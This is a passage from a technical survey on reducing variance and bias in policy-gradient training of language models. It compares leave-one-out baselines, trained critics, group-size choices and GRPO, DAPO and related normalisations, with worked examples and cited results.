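The responses are independent given the prompt, so b_i is independent of response i and the gradient estimate is unbiased.

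It is simpler to subtract the group mean r̄, which includes the response's own reward. That breaks the independence condition, and Gong and colleagues accordingly call the result biased. The bias is harmless, though. The group mean is r_i/G plus (G − 1)/G times b_i, and hence

r_i − r̄ = (G − 1)/G × (r_i − b_i).

Every term shrinks by the same factor, so the two estimates point in the same direction for every batch, not just on average. With four responses, the group mean gives three quarters of the RLOO gradient. A learning rate one third higher makes up the difference, and Adam mostly cancels a constant factor anyway. If group sizes vary within a batch, the factor varies too, and prompts with small groups get less weight than under RLOO. Han and Hu conclude that RLOO and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that only subtracts the group mean, are practically the same algorithm. Standard GRPO also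 divides by the group's standard deviation, which varies between prompts.

An estimated baseline is noisier than a known one. Han and Hu give the exact variance. Let V be the single-response variance with the true expected reward as baseline. Then for G independent responses to one prompt, RLOO has variance

V/G + (‖∇J‖² + Var(r) × E[‖s‖²]) / (G(G − 1)).

The second term is the price of not knowing the expected reward. In the example at p = 0.2:

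| Responses to the prompt | No baseline | Leave-one-out | Expected reward, if known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0512 | 0.0544 | 0.0288 |
| 4 | 0.0256 | 0.0187 | 0.0144 |
| 16 | 0.0064 | 0.0038 | 0.0036 |

With two responses per prompt, the leave-one-out baseline makes the gradient estimate slightly noisier than using no baseline, but with 16 it works nearly as well as the prompt's true mean reward. This doesn't settle how large G, the number of responses per prompt, should be, because a larger G means a fixed budget of responses covers fewer prompts.

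A group in which every response gets the same reward contributes nothing to the gradient estimate, because every r_i − b_i is zero. For G = 4 and p = 0.2, this happens in 41% of groups. These zeros don't bias the estimate, because larger gradients from the mixed groups offset them.

### A trained critic

The older approach takes the baseline from a trained critic, or value model, which predicts the reward from a partial response. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses one. A critic needs only one response per prompt, and it can change its prediction partway through the response. If a proof has gone wrong by token 500, a good critic already predicts a low reward, so the mistake doesn't count against every later token.

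The gradient estimate now has a separate baseline for each token,

the sum over t of s_t × (r − V(x, y_<t)),

where s_t is the score of token t, y_<t is the text before it and V is the critic's prediction. Given the prompt and the earlier text, token t's score still averages zero, and V is a fixed number. The proof for whole responses therefore works token by token. V can be badly wrong, and the expected gradient stays the same. A poor critic can only make the estimate noisier. The critic does have to be fixed before the responses are drawn, since one that has already trained on a response's reward is no longer independent of it.

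Even a perfect critic is not the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate, for the reason given above. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) calls using the critic as a baseline a heuristic with little formal justification, but acknowledges that PPO's success shows it is useful.

However, a critic as large as the policy roughly doubles the memory needed for trainable weights, their gradients and Adam's running averages, and it needs its own forward and backward passes over every response. A smaller critic would need less memory and computation. The critic generates no text, so it adds nothing directly to sampling time. Gong and colleagues describe the extra computation as substantial for reasoning models but report no measurements. Critics are also hard to train well. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) give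 this as one reason recent methods have moved to group averages, which require extra responses instead of an extra network.

### When a critic's errors do add bias

PPO usually goes a step further and lets the critic's prediction stand in for part of the reward itself. In the extreme case, the multiplier for token t is

V(x, y_≤t) − V(x, y_<t),

the change in the critic's prediction when the token appears. This is called bootstrapping. It can greatly reduce the noise, because the multiplier no longer depends on how the rest of the response happens to turn out. But V(x, y_≤t) depends on the sampled token, so it isn't a baseline, and the proof doesn't cover it. Greensmith and colleagues show that replacing the true expected reward with a critic's prediction adds a bias equal to the average of the score times the critic's error.

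Suppose a response begins with X or Y, each with probability 0.5, and the final reward averages 1 after X and 0 after Y. As in the earlier example with these tokens, P(X) = σ(φ), so the true gradient for φ is 0.25. Suppose also that the critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.4 after X and 0.6 after Y. If we use the critic only as a baseline, we subtract 0.5 from the reward, and the average gradient is still 0.25. If we bootstrap, the critic's prediction after the first token replaces the final reward. The multiplier is then 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for X and 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 for Y, and the average gradient is −0.05. Training would make X less likely even though it leads to higher reward, and larger batches would make this error more consistent.

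In practice PPO uses a compromise called generalised advantage estimation, which has a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the critic's predictions at later tokens cancel, so the critic serves only as a baseline. At λ = 0 the estimate is fully bootstrapped. In between, a reward at the end of the response counts with weight λᵏ in the estimate for a token k positions earlier. With λ = 0.95, that weight is about 0.6% for a token 100 positions from the end, so the multipliers for most tokens in a long response come almost entirely from the critic. Whether this improves the gradient estimate depends on how accurate the critic is.

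### Do longer responses give noisier gradients?

The score of a response is the sum of its tokens' scores. Each token's score averages zero whatever text came before it, so scores at different positions are uncorrelated, and E[‖s‖²] is the expected total of the tokens' squared score norms. If tokens contribute similar amounts, this total should grow in proportion to length. Multiplying by the reward complicates this, because the reward depends on all the tokens together.

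He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, checked this on Qwen2.5-7B. They generated 128 responses to one mathematics question and calculated the gradient from each response separately. Each gradient's squared distance from the mean of all 128 grew roughly linearly with response length.

That is decent but narrow evidence of a trend. The main measurement covers only the query, key and value weight matrices in the last layer's attention. The paper finds similar results for two more questions and for some weights in layer 14, but this is still one model on a handful of questions. The squared distances also depend on the rewards, since each gradient includes the response's reward relative to its group. A length that is more common among wrong answers would therefore look noisier or quieter partly because of its rewards. The accompanying derivation also ignores the covariances between tokens'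 contributions.

Li and colleagues found a much looser relationship. In their data, responses of the same length differed widely in the squared size of their scores, and within one group of responses to the same prompt, longer ones could even have smaller scores. However, they did not compute full gradients. They used a proxy based on the next-token probabilities,

1 − 2π(y_t) + the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary,

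which is the squared size of the gradient with respect to the model's final outputs, before the softmax. The proxy shows why length can mislead. If the model gives the sampled token probability 0.99 and spreads the rest thinly, the value is about 0.0001. With probability 0.5 it is about 0.25, as much as 2,500 of the confident tokens. A long stretch of routine algebra might therefore add less noise than one real choice about how to begin.

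The two findings are compatible if length predicts noise over a wide range of lengths but poorly within a group. If squared scores grow in proportion to length, then for 0/1 rewards, subtracting the expected reward helps unless correct responses are less than half as long as the average response. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time, using 1,000 tokens when it succeeds and 8,000 when it fails. The average length is 2,400 tokens and the best baseline is about 0.33, so subtracting the expected reward of 0.8 would be worse than using no baseline.

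### Baselines that allow for the size of the score

Computing b* exactly would require a separate gradient for every response. In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) replace the squared score with the response's length, so the baseline becomes a length-weighted average of the group's rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with eight responses per problem and fresh samples at every step. Single-attempt accuracy was 68.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 68.0% for GRPO, and 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 50.2% for GRPO. These differences are too small to mean much, and the baseline wasn't the only thing that changed, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

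The length-weighted average also includes the response's own reward. By the same algebra as before, this multiplies the response's expected contribution to the gradient by 1 minus its share of the group's total length. Because that factor is smaller for longer responses, it changes the direction of the expected gradient as well as its size, unlike the constant factor from the plain group mean. Leaving each response out of its own baseline would fix this without requiring more samples.

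Li and colleagues weight by their proxy instead, and recompute the baseline at each position using only the proxy's total up to that point. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with 16 responses per problem. The best scores each method reached on the 2025 AIME were:

| Baseline | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24.4% |
| Group mean, with GRPO's rescaling | 25.3% |
| Length-weighted | 27.3% |
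| Proxy-weighted, one baseline per response | 30.1% |
| Proxy-weighted, one baseline per position | 30.3% |

They also report that their method did about as well with four responses per problem as with 32, which cut the number of generated tokens by roughly two thirds. Several competing runs collapsed partway through training after the gradient suddenly grew much larger, so part of the method's advantage comes from staying stable long enough to keep improving. The gains are much larger than those Hao and colleagues found. Finding out which result is typical would require a comparison on other models, with learned rewards as well as automatic checks.

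## With a fixed budget, is it better to sample more prompts or more responses per prompt?

A budget of 512 responses per training step can cover 512 prompts with one response each, 64 prompts with eight each, or 8 prompts with 64 each. Which choice gives the least noisy gradient depends on where the baseline comes from. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that one response per prompt is best if a baseline is already available for every prompt. Gong and colleagues (2026) take the baseline from the responses themselves and derive a best number that is always at least two, and is about 18 for a widely used set of school mathematics problems.

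### Noise between prompts and noise within them

Let g(x) be the expected gradient on prompt x, so that ∇J is the average of g(x) over all prompts. The error of a gradient estimate from one prompt has two parts:

estimate − ∇J = (g(x) − ∇J) + (estimate − g(x)).

The first part depends on which prompt the batch contains, and the second on which responses the policy generates. For any given prompt, the second part averages to zero over the possible responses, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add.

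Write c₁ for the between-prompt variance, the average of ‖g(x) − ∇J‖², and W for the average within-prompt variance of the estimate from a single response. If the baseline for each prompt is fixed in advance, averaging over G responses divides only W by G, while averaging over B independent prompts divides both variances by B. The total is

c₁/B + W/(BG) = (G c₁ + W)/N.

With N fixed, raising G can only increase this variance. Another response to the same prompt helps average out only the noise from sampling responses, whereas a response to a new prompt also helps average out the noise from sampling prompts. In the extreme case, 512 responses to a single prompt would give a good estimate of the gradient on that prompt but little information about the gradient on the others.

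### When the group supplies the baseline

The leave-one-out baseline, the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, doesn't exist for G = 1, and for small G it is noisy. To find out how much this noise costs, Zhou and colleagues rewrite the leave-one-out gradient for a prompt as an average over all pairs of its responses. The pair i, j contributes

½ (s_i − s_j)(r_i − r_j),

where s is a response's score and r its reward. Statisticians call an average of this kind, which applies one symmetric function to every pair in a sample, a U-statistic. Its variance has a standard decomposition.

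Let e be a response's reward minus the prompt's expected reward. The expected reward cancels in r_i − r_j, so the pair's contribution equals

½ (s_i e_i + s_j e_j) − ½ (s_i e_j + s_j e_i).

The average of the first bracket over all pairs is the mean of s × e. This is the estimate we would get if we knew the expected reward and used it as the baseline. Its variance is c₂/G, where c₂ is the variance of the estimate from one response.

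The second bracket multiplies one response's score by another's reward error. These products have mean zero, so they add only noise. Each pair's term has variance c₃/2, where c₃ is Var(r) × E[‖s‖²] + ‖g(x)‖². The terms for the G(G − 1)/2 pairs are uncorrelated, so their average has variance c₃/(G(G − 1)). This is the extra variance from using a leave-one-out baseline.

Averaging c₂ and c₃ over prompts and adding the between-prompt part gives Gong and colleagues' formula for the expected squared error of the whole gradient:

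c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)).

With N = BG fixed, N times this error is

c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1).

The derivative with respect to G is c₁ − c₃/(G − 1)². Setting it to zero gives

G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁).

Zhou and colleagues had earlier obtained √(c₃/c₁) from an approximate version of the same argument. Neither formula depends on the budget N, so a developer who doubles the budget should double the number of prompts and keep G the same.

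### A worked example

Suppose c₁ = 1, c₂ = 100, c₃ = 49 and N = 512. Then G* = 1 + 7 = 8. At every G, the c₂ term contributes 100/512 ≈ 0.195 to the error. The other terms vary:

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Error from the choice of prompts | Error from estimating the baseline | Total, leave-one-out | Total, expected reward known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.002 | – | – | 0.197 |
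| 2 | 256 | 0.004 | 0.096 | 0.295 | 0.199 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.225 | 0.211 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.002 | 0.322 | 0.320 |

The last column uses Choi and colleagues' formula and is smallest at one response per prompt. The leave-one-out column also includes the variance added by estimating the baseline, which is large with two responses per prompt and negligible with 64.

The error is fairly flat near its minimum, staying within 5% of its lowest value with either 4 or 16 responses per prompt. N times the error exceeds its minimum by c₁(G − G*)²/(G − 1), so choosing a G that is too small increases the error more than choosing one that is too large by the same amount.

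### How much does the choice matter on real problems?

All the experiments in these papers use verifiable rewards, mostly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gong and colleagues estimated the variance ratios after 150 training steps on three synthetic tasks and two mathematics datasets. They used hundreds or thousands of prompts with as many responses to each, but computed gradients for only the last four of the model's 28 layers. On every dataset c₃ was within 10% of c₂, while c₁ was much smaller than both. Putting their ratios into the formula gives:

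| Problems | c₃/c₁ | Best G | Extra error at G = 2 | Extra error at G = 8 | Extra error at G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting numbers between bases | 7 | 3.6 | 20% | 20% | 420% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6.3 | 47% | 1% | 134% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7.4 | 50% | under 1% | 87% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 291 | 18.1 | 73% | 4% | 10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k (competition mathematics) | 507 | 23.5 | 78% | 6% | 4% |

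Eight responses per prompt is a decent choice on every task. On the two mathematics datasets, any number from 8 to 64 is within about 10% of the best. Sampling many responses per prompt is much worse only on the synthetic tasks, where the variance between prompts is a larger share of the total variance.

The best G also changes during training because it depends on the policy, although, as Zhou and colleagues emphasise, it does not depend on the budget. Gong and colleagues fixed the total number of responses and measured how the gradient's error varied with G at four checkpoints on each of four tasks. At some checkpoints the error depended strongly on G, and the best G differed between tasks and between checkpoints of the same task.

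Choi and colleagues tested the fixed-baseline result on the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO. Over 20 training steps, they compared one response per prompt with eight responses to an eighth as many prompts. Both runs used the same baseline, a pass rate recorded for each prompt in advance. Computing the variance exactly would have taken too much computation, so they estimated it from Adam's running averages by subtracting the square of the average gradient from the average squared gradient. The estimated variance was higher with eight responses per prompt at every step, and the gap was wider when the prompts mixed several subjects than when they were all mathematics.

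They plot this gap without giving numbers. By Gong and colleagues' ratios, going from one response per prompt to eight with a perfect baseline would raise the variance by 1% or 2% on either mathematics dataset, but by 82% on base conversion. The advice to use as many prompts as possible may therefore matter a good deal for mixed training data but hardly at all for a single mathematics dataset.

None of the papers measured c₃/c₁ with a learned reward. The formula still holds for a learned reward, and G* doesn't depend on the reward's scale or zero point, because rescaling multiplies c₁ and c₃ by the same factor and shifting changes neither. But RLHF prompts are usually more varied than a set of mathematics problems, which might raise c₁ and favour smaller groups.

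### Does a better G produce a better model?

Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with 1,024 responses per step, varying the number of responses per prompt from 4 to 128. Averaged over five runs, 32 responses per prompt gave the highest test accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset, with one run per setting. The best number of responses per prompt was 64 with budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 responses per step, and 128 with a budget of 4,096.

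They suspect that the shift to 128 comes from the limited supply of prompts. But sampling prompts without replacement reduces the between-prompt error by about the same amount at every G (c₁ divided by the dataset size), so it wouldn't move the optimum. Chance is a simpler explanation, since all six accuracies at the largest budget were between 76.7% and 77.6%.

Gong and colleagues instead adjust G during training. At steps 0, 25 and 50, and every 50 steps after that, their program draws a separate pilot sample, estimates c₁ and c₃ from it, and sets G for the following steps.

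The hard part is estimating c₁. Gradients estimated from a few responses differ between prompts even if the true gradients are identical, so the raw estimate of c₁ is too high by c₂/g + c₃/(g(g − 1)), where g is the number of pilot responses per prompt. In the worked example with g = 32, this bias is 3.2, three times c₁, and would roughly halve the chosen G. Subtracting an estimate of the bias can leave a value near or below zero, which would make the chosen G enormous. Gong and colleagues subtract the bias but then add a penalty for uncertainty, which keeps the estimated c₁ from getting too close to zero. This gave a lower average gradient error than both simpler methods for 27 of the 30 pilot sizes tested.

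They then compared adaptive training with fixed values of G. On four tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 512 responses per step and five runs per setting, the final accuracies were:

| Responses per prompt | Base conversion | GSM8K | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.8% | 78.7% | 62.6% |
| 4 | 70.2% | 79.3% | 63.7% |
| 8 | 68.9% | 79.1% | 63.4% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 79.1% | 62.1% |
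| 64 | 61.0% | 78.8% | 58.0% |
| Adaptive | 70.6% | 80.2% | 64.4% |

The results for fixed G fit the variance ratios quite well. Performance on base conversion is best at G = 4 and much worse at G = 64, while performance on GSM8K barely changes with G. Adaptive training beats the best fixed G by less than a point on both tasks, and its GSM8K accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.2 points across runs.

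On competition mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, adaptive training averaged 45.1% across ten tests, while fixed group sizes of 16, 32 and 64 averaged 44.2%, 41.4% and 44.5%. The theory doesn't explain why 32 should do worse than both 16 and 64, so differences of up to three points may be noise, and adaptive training led the fixed size of 64 by only 0.6 points. On code, adaptive training had the best average accuracy over eight sampled answers, at 38.1% against 37.6% for the best fixed group size.

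The pilot samples took between 7% and 10% of the training time. The fixed-G runs had the same number of updates, with no extra training in place of the pilot sampling. For most developers, trying two or three values of G on a short run is probably good enough.

### How much could a better baseline save?

A developer who can get a good baseline some other way no longer needs large groups. At best, the baseline is the true expected reward and the developer samples one response per prompt. By Gong and colleagues' ratios, the error is then 38% below the lowest leave-one-out error on base conversion, but only 10% below it on GSM8K and 8% below it on competition mathematics.

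A real baseline has errors. If they are random with mean zero, sampling one response per prompt is better than using the best group size, G*, only if the baseline is at least as accurate as the average reward of about (G* − 1)/2 responses. That is four responses in the worked example and about 12 on competition mathematics.

### Reading the baseline from the model's internal states

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, at every token it processes. Hidden states contain information about how hard a problem is for the model and whether its answer is likely to be right. Choi and colleagues propose POISE, a method that uses hidden states to predict a prompt's expected reward.

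The predictor, or probe, is a linear regression. Its inputs are the model's hidden states, averaged separately over the last few tokens of the prompt and the last few tokens of the reasoning, and three measures of how uncertain the model was about each next token. Training already computes the hidden states, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Using a probe on a response's own hidden states to set its baseline would bias the gradient, because those states partly indicate whether the response is correct. POISE therefore samples two responses per prompt and computes each one's baseline from the other's hidden states. The two responses are independent given the prompt, so the gradient stays unbiased. After computing the baselines, POISE refits the probe on recent data to predict each response's reward from the other's hidden states.

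Choi and colleagues checked these choices by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics with the same number of responses per update. The averages over seven competitions were:

| Source of the baseline | Responses per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reading the response's own states | 1 | 40.7% |
| Probe reading only the prompt | 1 | 47.5% |
| Separate critic (PPO) | 1 | 49.3% |
| Probe reading the other response's states (POISE) | 2 | 50.1% |

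The model scored 25.8% before training. A baseline computed from the prompt alone also keeps the estimate unbiased and allows twice as many prompts within the same budget, but here the more accurate baseline justified sampling a second response per prompt.

The main comparison used 92,000 prompts from six subjects, including mathematics, code and science. Each method had the same computing budget, and each update used 512 responses. The averages over 17 benchmarks were:

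| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO with a critic | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

The comparison with leave-one-out is the cleanest because only the baseline differs. At G = 2, nearly half the gradient's error can come from estimating the baseline, so a better baseline can help most there. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, also differs from POISE in that it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation and filters out prompts whose responses all get the same reward.

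Leave-one-out with pairs did about as well as DAPO with groups of eight. The formula gives equal errors at these two sizes when c₃/c₁ is 7, the value for base conversion, so the tie would make sense if mixed subjects also make gradients vary a lot between prompts. But the table has no error bars, and POISE leads PPO by less than a point. POISE's clearer advantage over PPO is that it doesn't have to train a second large model.

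### Keeping a running value for each prompt

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* uses one response per prompt, with the policy's estimated success rate on that prompt as the baseline. It calculates this rate from running counts of successes and failures for each prompt. When a prompt is sampled again, both counts are multiplied by a factor below 1 before the new result is added. The factor is smaller if the policy has changed more since the prompt was last sampled. With 6 successes, 2 failures and a factor of 0.9, a new success changes the counts to 6.4 and 1.8, and the estimated success rate rises from 0.75 to 0.78.

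The program calculates the gradient with the old value, 0.75, before updating it with the new result. The baseline is therefore independent of the new response, so subtracting it adds no bias. In the paper's experiments, subtracting the baseline cut the variance of the reward signal by nearly half. Meanwhile, the share of GRPO's responses that contributed nothing because their group had identical rewards rose from about 60% to over 80%.

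The paper trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems using a Python interpreter and tested it on five competitions. With a majority vote over 32 attempts, the single-stream method scored 63.8% and GRPO 60.4%, but the average accuracy of individual attempts was almost the same, at 56.0% and 55.7%. The single-stream method also rescales rewards across the batch and picks prompts with uncertain outcomes more often, so even the majority-vote gain may not come from the baseline.

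The main drawback is that the program must draw eight responses to every prompt before training starts, to set the initial values. For Choi and colleagues' 92,000 prompts, that would be 736,000 responses, twice as many as two passes of training with two responses per prompt. The paper suggests sharing these starting values between runs that use the same model and prompts. Choi and colleagues object that, without starting values, the running value is uninformative until training has returned to a prompt several times, which may never happen with a large dataset. Their probe can make predictions for prompts it was not trained on.

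Sampling one response per prompt also saves waiting time, because a group isn't complete until its slowest response finishes. In a simulation of tasks with very uneven durations, the single-stream method collected 24 responses in 112 seconds, while three groups of eight took 486 seconds. But the single-stream method started 48 responses and kept the first 24 to finish. This favours short responses, so the batch no longer follows the policy's distribution and the gradient estimate can be biased.

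## Which common changes make the batch estimate a different objective?

A gradient estimate that is biased for J is often unbiased, or nearly so, for another objective. Training then optimizes that objective instead, and how much the bias matters depends on what that objective is.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. With β = 0, J is the average of p over prompts. If a method instead maximises the average of h(p), for some increasing function h, its gradient on one prompt is h′(p)∇p. The method therefore gives an improvement on that prompt weight h′(p), whereas J gives every prompt weight 1.

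In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), Davis and Recht show that several popular algorithms have this form. Their argument covers any method that multiplies each response's score by a number depending only on whether that response is correct and how many others are. Suppose s of the others are correct, and the multiplier is b for a correct response and a for a wrong one. The response's expected contribution is (b − a)∇p, because the score times a constant averages to zero. Averaging over s gives ∇p times a weight that depends only on p.

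### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a very large group, the mean is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), whatever any single response turns out to be. Subtracting the mean then has no effect on the expected gradient, and the division turns it into

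∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

So GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p rather than the average of p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) works in the opposite direction, deriving GRPO's update from the arcsine objective.

Real groups are small. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact update when k of G responses are correct. It is √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average score of the correct responses and the average score of the wrong ones. Averaging over k gives the weight for any group size:

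| Success rate p | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Division, very large groups | 7.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Division, 8 responses | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Division, 2 responses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because multiplying every weight by the same factor is equivalent to changing the learning rate. In the large-group limit, a prompt that the policy solves 2% of the time gets 3.6 times the weight of one that it solves half the time. With eight responses, the ratio is only 1.4. The true standard deviation at p = 0.02 is 0.14, but a group of eight with at least one correct and one wrong response has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, so dividing by it always amplifies the rewards less than in the large-group limit. GRPO favours very easy prompts just as much as very hard ones, though people often describe it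 as favouring hard prompts.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the effect using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. They treated each problem as a separate one-parameter policy. Problems that the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time account for 13.9% of the total gradient without the division, and 24.7% with it in very large groups. In a simulated training run with groups of eight responses, these problems accounted for 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

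The division also weakens the KL penalty if the program adds the penalty afterwards. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation σ without changing β gives the same balance between reward and penalty as multiplying β by σ. As the policy gets better at a prompt, σ shrinks and so does the penalty's influence. In the two-response example with β = 1, the policy that maximizes J chooses A with probability 0.73. With GRPO's division and groups of eight responses, training settles at about 0.91. With very large groups, the penalty never balances the reward, and the policy ends up always choosing A.

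With graded rewards, such as those from a reward model, the updates may not be the gradient of any objective, because two policies can have the same average reward on a prompt but different standard deviations, so 1/σ is not a function of the average reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses, dividing by σ keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The policy then learns to beat a frozen copy of itself as often as possible, regardless of the margin. Suppose responses that begin with X earn 10 three times in ten and otherwise 0, while responses that begin with Y always earn 1. X has the higher average reward, 3, but loses to Y 70% of the time, so training on pairs makes X less likely.

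The same paper tested larger groups using a reward with a bonus for diverse answers. With the division, training settles at answer probabilities that differ by up to 0.19 from those without it. Trained 9-billion-parameter models ended up within 0.01 of the predicted values.

The division is attractive for a learned reward because it enlarges the tiny gradients that come from nearly equal rewards. But if the responses are about equally good, the differences between their rewards are mostly the reward model's errors, and the division enlarges those too.

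### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, L, so it multiplies the score by (r − b)/L, where b is the baseline. For a fixed b, the result is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average of (r − b)/L.

The baseline is no longer neutral, because the policy can change the average of 1/L by writing longer or shorter responses. With b = 0.5, the multipliers are:

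| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.005 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong | −0.005 | −0.0005 |

Training therefore favors short correct responses over long ones, and long wrong responses over short ones. A policy that often fails on a prompt can reduce the penalty by making its wrong responses longer.

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, which removes this preference. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, so every token counts equally within a batch, but a batch of long responses produces a smaller update.

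He et al. treat the length bias in GRPO and DAPO as affecting only the size of the update, which shrinks as responses get longer during training. They assume that response lengths are fixed and unrelated to correctness. Under that assumption, GRPO's gradient has less noise relative to its size than DAPO's or Dr. GRPO's, because long responses give noisier gradients and GRPO gives them less weight.

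VL Norm weights each response by 1/L, or a power of it, where L is the response's length, and rescales the weights in each group to a fixed sum. The paper that introduced it calls the method unbiased. But with weights of 1/L, the proportions within a group are the same as GRPO's, so the preference for long wrong responses remains. The method may still be worth using despite this bias. In the paper's test on the Countdown puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model, DAPO with VL Norm reached plain DAPO's final accuracy after 375 steps instead of 1,000, and finished 4.6 percentage points higher.

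### Dropping prompts whose responses all score alike

Bay and Yearick calculate that, with eight responses per prompt, all responses would get the same reward in 44% of groups on Big-Math. With 64 responses, the share would be 17%. These groups add nothing to a leave-one-out gradient, so dropping them saves some arithmetic and leaves the estimate unchanged, as long as the sum is still divided by the original number of prompts.

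DAPO goes further and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. This changes which prompts are in the batch but not the expected direction of the gradient, although *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty. The direction stays the same because the other groups contribute zero, so the average gradient over mixed groups is the average over all groups divided by the share that are mixed.

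Suppose half of the prompts have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.02, with eight responses each. A group is mixed 99% of the time for the first kind and 15% of the time for the second. After filtering, the hard prompts make up 13% of the batch instead of 50%. But a hard prompt's group now always contains a success, so its average gradient is 6.7 times as large as before. Multiplying the share of the batch by the increase in average gradient gives 0.88 for both kinds of prompt, compared with 0.5 without the filter. Filtering therefore raises the effective learning rate by 75% without changing the balance between the two kinds of prompt.

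*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a different objection, that on hard prompts the filter teaches the policy to avoid observed mistakes instead of strengthening rare successes. The average gradient has no such imbalance. The paper proves that the filter amplifies the average multiplier much more for wrong responses than for correct ones. At p = 0.02 with eight responses, the multiplier grows by a factor of about 7.6 for wrong responses and barely changes for correct ones. But correct responses are also 6.7 times as common in the groups that remain, while wrong ones are slightly rarer, so both contributions to the average gradient grow by a factor of 6.7.

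Some other filters do change the balance. If a program keeps resampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, the hard prompt above gets its 6.7-fold amplification without appearing less often. *ReNCE* (2026) trains only on prompts where at least half the responses are wrong and at least one is correct. With a leave-one-out gradient and eight responses per prompt, this rule would give a weight of 0.98 to a prompt with p = 0.2 and 0.10 to a prompt with p = 0.8. Training with these weights no longer maximises average accuracy, though it may be a sensible use of computing time.

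DAPO's filter changes the objective if the loss includes a KL penalty. The penalty has a gradient on every prompt, so dropping the groups where all the responses are correct removes the penalty on those prompts. With a learned reward, exact ties are rare, so a filter would have to drop groups whose rewards are merely similar. Those groups have small but nonzero gradients, so dropping them also changes the objective.

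### Screening prompts before generating the full group

DAPO's filter generates whole groups of responses before discarding them. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this computation by first generating only four to eight responses per prompt. If these are all correct or all wrong, it drops the prompt. Otherwise it generates the rest and uses all 24 in a leave-one-out update.

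This changes the objective because some prompts that fail the screen would have given a mixed group after 24 responses. The paper works out the effect by subtracting the expected gradient of the dropped prompts from the full gradient. With n screening responses, m further ones and N = n + m, the weight is

1 − (m/N) [pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ] − (nm / (N(N − 1))) [p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹].

With 4 screening responses out of 24, the weights are 0.23 at p = 0.02, 0.64 at p = 0.2 and 0.88 at p = 0.5. Screening therefore shifts training towards prompts of medium difficulty, which is the opposite effect to GRPO's division. The weight is always positive, so a policy that solves every prompt is still the best one.

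The argument for accepting this shift is that training on the dropped prompts would have improved the policy little for the compute used. For p below 1/4 or above 3/4, the squared size of a prompt's gradient is less than 4Np(1 − p) times the variance of its estimate, and this bound goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In the reported experiments, training with screening reached target accuracies 3.3 times faster on average, counting generation time, with speedups ranging from 1.1 to 6.1. A 7-billion-parameter model took 3.6 hours instead of 13.5 to reach 45% on one mathematics test. However, the preprint has carried a notice since September 2025 that it contains an unresolved issue and that its results may change, though the formula for the weights does not depend on the experiments.

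### Taking the logarithm of an average

Suppose we want to maximise the logarithm of an average reward μ, and estimate it by taking the logarithm of the batch's average. The estimate will be too low on average. The logarithm curves downwards, so it lies below its tangent at μ:

log z ≤ log μ + (z − μ)/μ.

Let z be the batch average, and let μ be its expected value. By Jensen's inequality for the logarithm, E[log z] ≤ log μ. The two sides are equal only if z never varies.

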